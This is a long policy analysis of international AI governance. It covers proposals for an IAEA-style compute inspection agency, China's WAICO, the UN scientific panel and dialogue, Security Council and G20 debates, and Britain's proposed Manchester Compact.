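The case for an IAEA-style agency rests on treating AI chips somewhat like nuclear material. Both are expensive and have civilian and military uses, and inspectors can count them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares a training run to uranium enrichment because each uses a large, power-hungry plant to turn an input that governments can control into something potentially dangerous. Chips are the easier input to control. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list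 has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cut off from new supplies soon falls behind, whereas it could store uranium for decades.

But most of those suppliers are in the United States and allied countries. In 2024, Belfield judged that China was years or even decades from building its own supply chain. Huawei still produces only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia, but Meituan has since trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. An agency could not count China's chips from foreign suppliers' records alone, so it would need access to Chinese factories, just as the nuclear agency needs access to enrichment plants.

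Hidden chips would also be harder to find than hidden uranium. Border guards can detect radiation, and centrifuges shed tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips give no such signal. Their power use and heat may reveal a large site, but any other data centre would show the same signs.

Nuclear safeguards already apply to commercial power companies, so private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Those companies' governments worried from the start that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure. According to a 1998 agency history quoted by Baker, there was no known substantiated leak of safeguards information. But governments built the first nuclear plants and usually understood them as well as the operators did, whereas private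 companies lead AI research and employ most of the experts an inspectorate would need to hire.

The analogy is weakest after training, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can copy them. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves less in it, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The agency's board can call for the return of nuclear material, but nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of a file.

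The amount of compute that matters also keeps falling. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. The rate may have changed since 2023, but even a much slower decline would make a fixed compute limit obsolete while the 8 kg figure for plutonium still held.

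It is also unclear where a limit on compute should start. Belfield treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. An American executive order used that figure until President Trump revoked it in 2025, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Governments chose both numbers as rough proxies for capability, and nothing in particular happens to a model at either point. Nuclear experts also disagree about the right quantity of material, but critical mass narrows the range of plausible answers, and compute has no equivalent physical threshold.

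The idea of a conversion time carries over to AI, but the time varies with the number of chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly five months on 100,000 H100 chips and about two weeks on a million. An inspector who visited every three months would probably catch the longer run in progress but could easily miss the shorter one. Inspectors would therefore have to visit a site more often the more chips it had.

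Recent papers focus on this measurement problem. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical quantities that experts from rival countries can check against the same standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds nothing comparable for AI, because methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to settle a disagreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that unless its designers solve this problem, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the nuclear agency's form "without its epistemic foundation". That is right about measuring capabilities but too pessimistic about an agency with a narrower job, such as counting chips and checking how long they ran. Inspectors could agree on those physical measurements and use them to estimate how big a training run could have been, though not what the model can do.

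### The powers that safeguards exempt

The five recognised nuclear powers have never accepted full safeguards. Each chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024 the agency concluded that material at the selected facilities in these countries had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The inspections do not restrict the five countries' arsenals. The five countries offered them largely to reassure other states, which feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

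This is a serious problem for the model, because an AI agency would exist mainly to check the United States and China. If it copied the nuclear arrangement closely, it would inspect Brazil and Japan thoroughly, while the countries with the most capable systems chose what to show it. The final step of the nuclear process, reporting a country to the Security Council, would also achieve little against Washington or Beijing, since either could veto the response.

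New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better precedents for inspecting great powers. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, where the hosts put soft covers over the warheads so that visitors could count them without seeing their design. That worked between two states with similar arsenals. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for every member, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers that organisation an important precedent for inspecting chips. An AI agency would probably need the convention's equal rules more than the NPT's division between nuclear powers and everyone else.

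In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, which then had a nuclear monopoly, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is among the 43 works Hatz reviews, think that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, a body that the United States leads because it is ahead in AI resembles the plan that failed. The American lead over China in AI is about half a year, a much smaller advantage than the monopoly of 1946. But a narrow gap is not enough for mutual vulnerability, because each government would also have to believe that the race endangers its own country.

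### Other institutional models

Nuclear safeguards are one of several models. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sorted the possible tasks of international bodies into four types.

| Body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess risks and benefits and build scientific agreement | The UN's climate panel | Little settled science, and political pressure |
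| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | The IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency | Getting states to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, models and compute for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models, and drawing talent away from them |

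In these terms, OpenAI's September proposal covers only the standards part of a governance organisation. Ho and colleagues describe compliance checks that vary in how intrusive they are. States might report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, or an outside body might review whether each country has adopted and enforces the right laws, as the civil aviation agency does. Inspecting data centres would be the most intrusive option and the hardest to agree on. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to airlines from countries without aviation certification. They also warn that a club of like-minded countries can decide faster but may find it harder to bring in others later, which is the risk in starting with OpenAI's ten partners.

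Belfield's four institutions are meant to reinforce one another. National regulation of large training runs comes first, and an International AI Agency would then align the national rules and eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would bar large exports of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. The reward for compliance is access to chips, which is a stronger incentive than the access to models that OpenAI offers.

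However, Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at American export controls, and Western fear of espionage. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least let China regain access to chips if it allowed others to verify its compliance, which Belfield considers an improvement on the present controls. But China is already learning to make these chips itself, and it might see the offer as a demand to submit to inspectors from an agency it had no part in designing.

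Belfield also answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that states disagree about the risks, and Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and Belfield replies that frontier training needs enormous physical facilities. The third is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful. The point about physical facilities is strong for the largest training runs, but, as Belfield acknowledges, it depends on AI progress continuing to require ever more compute. Testing has produced some of the missing evidence, for instance in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, but it has not led governments to agree on what to forbid.

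Baker is the most optimistic of these writers about verification. Baker, who did the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that two things happen first. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and code on them, and governments must set up a limited system that they can expand later. Nuclear safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors, and expanded to hidden sites only after a near miss in Iraq. Baker's conclusion is about whether checks could work if states wanted them, and gives little indication of whether states will.

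Hatz finds that most studies of an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits, and many recommend combining features of several organisations instead. Designers can still learn from the places where the comparison does not fit, because these show which nuclear methods to leave out. Those would include a fixed significant quantity, exemptions for the leading powers, and a referral process whose outcome those powers can veto.

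## China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed in 2025 and founded with 28 other states in July 2026. Its main task is to help developing countries obtain and use AI, and the official summaries of its founding agreement don't mention limits on frontier AI or inspections. The US-led forum that OpenAI wanted would do different work and is still a proposal.

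### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on July 26, 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li described global AI governance as fragmented and called for a framework of rules with broad support. The Trump administration had released its AI action plan a few days earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Li's proposal built on two earlier Chinese initiatives, a set of governance principles from 2023 and a 2024 plan to help poorer countries develop AI skills.

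Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on July 16, 2026, alongside representatives of the other founders. Serbia's government had approved its membership three weeks earlier, and said it hoped for joint research and shared experience (Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026)). Xi Jinping opened that year's conference on July 17, the first time he had spoken there in person.

The agreement stayed open for signature until July 31, according to *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement*, from Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed in the last two days, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37.

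### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, gives a longer summary. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any state may join.

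Neither summary explains how the Council votes, whether every member sits on it, who pays for the Secretariat, or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), also found that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. The voting rule would show how much control the other members have over WAICO. With one vote each, they could outvote China. If votes followed contributions, China would probably dominate, since its economy is far larger than any other member's. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 on China's initiative, mostly bases votes on contributions. China has about 26% of the votes there, enough to block major decisions that need 75%.

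According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities. The first is capacity building, which covers training, joint research and access to AI services. The second is matching countries that need AI applications with suppliers, and encouraging them to build open-source software together. The third is supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards so that different countries' systems can work together.

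China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute gives WAICO a wider role. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises the institute's comparison of American and Chinese policy, which lists common risk classes for large models, transparency standards, a fund for training and computing infrastructure, and joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. The official summaries do not mention the fund or the risk classes, so these may be more hopes than settled plans. Even this longer list does not include a training threshold, licensing of developers or inspectors.

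A legal scholar writing for Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, took up Li's proposal and argued that WAICO should be partly modelled on the IAEA, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The founders seem to have chosen a much weaker design. WAICO is legally a treaty organisation, but its members' known duties are closer to those in a standards body with a training programme.

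Caixin Global notes that WAICO is also outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026), Guterres told Wang that the UN would support WAICO in playing an important role. His attendance and reported support give the organisation some legitimacy, but do not make it answerable to the UN's members, who had opened their own talks on AI governance in Geneva earlier that month.

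### Who joined and who stayed out

The table follows SESEC's grouping, which puts Russia in Asia.

| Region | Founders, July 16 | Signed July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
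| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, and neither did India or Thailand, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, so any limits WAICO adopted on frontier AI would restrain Chinese developers but not American ones.

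A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people, according to SESEC. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or two fifths of the total, so the estimate is a little high. Ten of the 29 founders are African, but speakers at a Brookings meeting of AI policy experts a week after the signing remarked on how few African states had taken part. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 as part of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, though Russia, Belarus and Serbia do not fit it well.

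Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, argues that the United States stayed out because it opposes AI regulation, and the European Union because it has its own binding law built on different principles. Rivalry with China is a likelier reason for the American absence, because WAICO does not appear to regulate anything. That rivalry need not keep other Western countries away. Britain, France, Germany and Italy all became founding members of the infrastructure bank despite American objections, but none of them has joined WAICO. The bank offers contracts and a share in lending decisions, while WAICO mainly benefits countries that are short of AI.

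Some members also belong to American or European arrangements. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments like these don't seem to regard joining WAICO as choosing a side.

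### What members can expect to receive

Xi opened the conference with several pledges. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. It will also set up centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and install an AI early-warning system for severe weather in 30 countries. These are promises by China rather than by WAICO, and a country may not need to join WAICO to benefit. Split equally among only the other 36 members, the training places would come to about 28 per country per year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry in Lesotho, but not to the AI industry of Indonesia or Brazil.

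Blablová concludes that WAICO is mostly a "container" for work China already does with individual countries. Experts at Brookings were harsher, calling it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. Users can download these models without joining an organisation, and Chatham House cites a count of nearly a billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

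Many members lack computing power more than anything else. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. China can supply models far more easily than computing power, because its own developers are short of chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society writes that practitioners told him training the best Chinese models still depends largely on Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad.

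Even the supply of models may shrink. In July the Financial Times and Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models and had discussed them with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to stop publishing. Officials may not have consulted those labs yet, or may be considering something narrower. If Beijing did close its best models to overseas users, WAICO's other members would be left with older ones, and China would be restricting access to technology much as it accuses the United States of doing.

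### China's position on governing AI

Chinese officials treat development as the main purpose of AI governance. According to the Zhongjiao institute, a Chinese submission to the UN describes development as a fundamental human right in the digital era and rejects global AI rules dictated by a few developed countries. On this view, a state too poor to use AI is suffering an injustice that international rules should correct. Xi warned in July against "new historical injustice in AI" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

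The second principle is the equality of sovereign states, under which each country should take part in making the rules and choose its own technology and its own laws on data and content. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, objects that in practice this means deferring to governments that control information. He sees the principle as a way to keep human rights law out of digital governance.

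China also opposes technological monopoly, by which it mainly means American export controls and closed models. Its officials present open-source AI as a public good, but China also has much to gain from it, as García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains in the CEIAS collection. Free models attract users who care more about cost than about small gains in performance, and they make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But Chinese companies cannot charge much either, and García Herrero doubts that they will earn enough to keep competing.

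Official Chinese texts do address loss of control, mostly as a general principle. The 2023 governance initiative states that AI should always remain under human control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

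Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive material out of model outputs. Most companies treat safety as compliance with the regulators' rules. Some of China's safety institutions are paying more attention to the risk of losing control of AI, but Graylin expects proposals based on that risk to make little progress in Beijing. He thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. Chatham House adds that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies, including the internet regulator.

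These are impressions from a week of conversations, and not everyone shares them. The experts at Brookings disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds. American negotiators who proposed a rule on human control for an international agreement could still quote Xi in support of it, though they would have to work out what each side meant by "human control."

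### The dispute over its purpose

Caster reads WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing makes its approach to technology seem normal. In Caster's view, WAICO can do this without replacing any existing forum, by training officials, convening governments and coordinating standards until Chinese practice becomes ordinary. Its members can then argue for that practice elsewhere. Caster calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe. India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine, sees WAICO as a way to win votes, since developing countries form the majority in the forums where governments will negotiate AI rules. WAICO's 37 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership, a useful start if they vote together.

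Western critics' view of a contest with the United States also appears in Chinese state media. An opinion article in China Daily called Li's 2025 proposal "a counterweight to the US' framework for AI development". Shinan Hao, of Shanghai International Studies University, compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has built ports, railways and telecoms networks abroad. In Eco-Business's *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Hao said that Chinese companies could gain a "first-mover advantage" in new markets as countries adopted their models and technical standards.

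Xue Lan, who heads Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, rejected this reading in the same article. He said that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine, and called the idea of using technical help to impose Chinese values "a far-fetched fantasy". He added that China would welcome the United States if it wanted to help train people from developing countries. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist from Karachi, also presents WAICO as an answer to exclusion, writing in China Economic Net's *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance is giving way to "something more representative". Guterres said at the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

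The complaint about exclusion is well founded. The G7 countries discussed AI standards among themselves in June, and OpenAI's September list of partners included only two developing countries, India and Kenya. When Washington cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models in June, even allies had no say. Blablová thinks such sudden changes may make China look like the more predictable partner. Asia Times, which is otherwise wary of WAICO, accepts that an offer of training and practical cooperation "addresses a real gap".

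Much of this argument is about China's motives, but China can want both to help Zambia train engineers and to win Zambia's vote. Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intent, but finds that WAICO's programme closely matches a fund for AI in poorer countries that Guterres has proposed. He advises engaging with WAICO, because a boycott would leave the training of officials across the developing world to China. Whether members can shape WAICO is a more useful question than what Xi intends. A Secretariat that Beijing staffed and paid for would support Caster's view, while a Council that sometimes overruled China would support Xue's.

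### Could it become the global body?

WAICO was barely functioning in the first weeks after the signing. Its members were still settling its leadership, according to SESEC, and on August 13 Lea Thome wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little was known about it. By then it had an agreement, a home city, 37 signatories and China's pledges. Graylin suggested watching over the next 90 days for a first programme of work, and for any request for observer status from a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

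No known rule would prevent WAICO from growing into a global body. Any state can join, and the Council can create working groups on new subjects. Inspections would probably need a separate agreement, as they do at the IAEA. The larger obstacle is that American officials would object to joining an organisation that their main rival founded and hosts in Shanghai, just as Chinese officials would object to a network run from the US Commerce Department.

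Some of Graylin's Chinese contacts seem to want a body other than WAICO to handle the harder tasks. Several volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard, similar to the IAEA's and perhaps linked to the UN. Graylin calls this the most concrete opening for multilateral work he found in Shanghai, and he does not report that anyone wanted WAICO to run it. If Beijing agrees with them, WAICO could keep to training and technology while another body that includes the United States sets the tests.

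Hao warns of a worse outcome, in which Western governments treat Chinese participation in AI governance as an attempt to export standards, and developing countries face pressure to choose a side. Several of the experts at Brookings feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would reinforce the view of AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Separate standards would also make it harder for each side to interpret the other's warnings.

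But an agreement to limit frontier AI depends mainly on the United States and China, the two countries that build it, and WAICO does little to change what either would gain or lose from such an agreement. WAICO does not commit China to refuse limits, and China's insistence on sovereignty need not rule out inspections. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections of a suspected site at another member's request. Those rules apply equally to every member, including the United States, and Chinese officials say they want the same for AI.

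## The United Nations and the G20

The United States and China both belong to the United Nations and to the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. WAICO does not include the United States, and the network of institutes that OpenAI proposed in September would start without China. In 2026 the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI and held its first global conference on how to govern it. Britain takes over the G20's presidency in December and wants the members to agree on safety principles in 2027. The US government opposes new global structures for AI, which limits what either forum can do.

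### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have an equal say, created both bodies in August 2025 without a vote. Advisers whom Secretary-General Guterres convened in 2023 had proposed them, and governments endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and writes an annual report that can inform policy but not prescribe it.

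Choosing the members was more contentious than creating the Panel. In February 2026 Guterres nominated 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel nonetheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese experts, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of its co-chairs.

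The General Assembly can set up an advisory body such as the Panel over American objections. But the Panel can't make a company hand over a model or internal records, and much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies. Its members also had only about five months between their appointment and the first Dialogue, so their first assessment could hardly do more than synthesize published work, which is all the mandate requires.

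The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day annual meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the format as "non-negotiating". Participants compare practices and discuss the Panel's findings but do not draft treaties, so the Geneva meeting could not have produced binding commitments. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in that summer's AI meetings. The Dialogue is also short of money, because the UN gave it nothing new from its regular budget and it depends on voluntary contributions.

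### A roadmap in six annexes

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose that the Dialogue produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes. Governments would develop it over the first two meetings. The first meeting would set the agenda and test ideas. Regional consultations and written submissions would follow, and governments would bring more structured texts to the second meeting, scheduled for May 2027.

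| Aim | Annex | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
| | Information integrity | A declaration on authentic content, elections and human oversight |
| Sharing benefits | Capacity and access | Regional hubs, shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund |
| | AI in government | Minimum standards for buying, auditing and overseeing public systems |
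| Aligning rules | Interoperability | Minimum documentation, and templates for recognising each other's rules |
| | Institutions | Options for coordinating the bodies that already exist |

They argue for a single framework because work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one agreement. Climate, the best known of these cases, suggests how long that can take. Governments adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the first binding emissions limits in 1997, though the United States never ratified those limits. Nearly every country accepted the 2015 Paris Agreement, but it lets each one choose its own target. A similar schedule for AI would run into the 2040s.

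The Dialogue also has no mandate to negotiate, although the annexes are meant to be texts that governments can negotiate, and one is explicitly a negotiated declaration. The Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's format or start separate talks.

Only the first annex deals directly with frontier models. Common tests and risk categories would be useful to almost any later agreement, including one between only the United States and China, because both governments would at least be measuring the same things. But the tests would need the cooperation of companies that are mostly American. Camelli and de Mooij want those companies included, and warn that smaller states could otherwise have to bargain with firms as well as governments.

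### The companies at the Security Council

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. Passing one takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. France held the presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. Bengio and Altman spoke in the chamber. Amodei joined by video, as did Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

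Altman asked for common standards to measure what frontier models can do and how risky they are, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another of new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

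Among other things, Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which he thought every country could support, and for common testing standards. He went further than Altman by asking for a way to verify what models can do. Bengio wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system.

Both chief executives promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they called for a slower pace. The releases help explain why governments might not want to rely on such promises, though they don't prove bad faith, since a company can believe that a particular model is safe enough to release.

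Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were admitting that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", and he wanted a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for rules made within the UN.

The other three permanent members were less enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony" and forced others to take sides. He wanted countries to choose their own technology and promote open-source models. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said each state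 should decide how, and any talks should be held between governments and run by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Given these positions, a binding resolution that limited frontier AI would face at least one veto and perhaps three. A US veto would be the most certain. A Chinese veto is less certain because Beijing favours rules made at the UN, but a limit on publishing open-weight models would contradict what Fu had just recommended.

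### What the United States rejects

A day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He gave two reasons. He said "We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else", and he cited the economy, saying he was "not going to stifle growth" of something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In the same passage he promised to be "very careful".

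Other officials had said more precisely what the administration opposes. Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. On September 1, 2026, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

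The administration is therefore rejecting international institutions with authority over American developers, and anything that would slow those developers down. It still accepts some international cooperation on AI. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 together in the summer, and within days of the speech Washington agreed to a dialogue on AI with Beijing. The administration also accepts international texts about AI that suit its purposes, and had just sponsored one at the G20.

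This leaves some, but limited, room for an agreement. Two governments could exchange warnings or make matching promises without creating an institution. A limit on training runs would be much harder to agree on, even if no global body administered it, because it would slow American companies and Trump's objection on grounds of growth would still apply.

### The G20 under an American host

The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its members act by consensus, and the presidency rotates each year, so the host has a good deal of influence over what they discuss. The United States held the presidency in 2026. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2 and adopted the Carolina Principles. Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also attended. The principles favour applying each sector's existing rules over creating new regulators or laws specifically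 for AI. They are not binding, and leaders will consider them at their December summit near Miami, according to Forkast.

China signed too. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* attributes this to tactical pragmatism rather than a shared philosophy, which seems right given what Fu told the Security Council three weeks later. Beijing also gave up nothing by signing, because a non-binding text against new regulators does not stop it from regulating its own AI companies closely, as it already does. The ministers also agreed on the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity, industry and the workforce.

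Some observers had expected the G20 to set AI policy without the United States, which boycotted the group's Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that Washington could become a "rule-taker" if others agreed on a vision for AI without it. Ten months after the summit, the G20 was adopting American principles with the United States as host.

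In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) examined nine years of G20 documents and found a consistently cooperative approach to AI under successive presidencies, largely insulated from the rivalry between great powers. This counts against the idea that the United States and China can't sign the same text. However, the texts were probably easy to sign because they committed governments to so little, and an agreement on frontier AI would have to commit them to more.

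### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, first said in September that he would use the 2027 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico). He gave the details to a committee of MPs on November 30. His office's statement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and sets out four "guardrails":

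- **Human oversight.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Disclosure.** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Beneficial use.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from bad actors.

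Burnham acted on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute and quoted two passages from it to the MPs. The institute stressed its uncertainty, but thought that if development continues as it is now, AI could advance beyond people's ability to supervise it and serious harm could follow. It was particularly concerned about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham also told the committee that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

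The first guardrail is the hardest to meet. The same institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took that guardrail or Altman's promise to the Security Council literally might have to forbid the next generation of models until someone found such proof. Burnham has not proposed such a ban or set a training threshold, and his office's statement doesn't explain what would happen to a country or company that ignored the guardrails.

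The independent checks could have a more immediate effect. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the committee's Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. He is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. Existing national institutes could do this work, so the Compact would not need the new global body that Washington opposes. It is unclear whether companies would show the experts enough. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to make AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, were worried about the pace, but he did not say whether Anthropic would disclose more.

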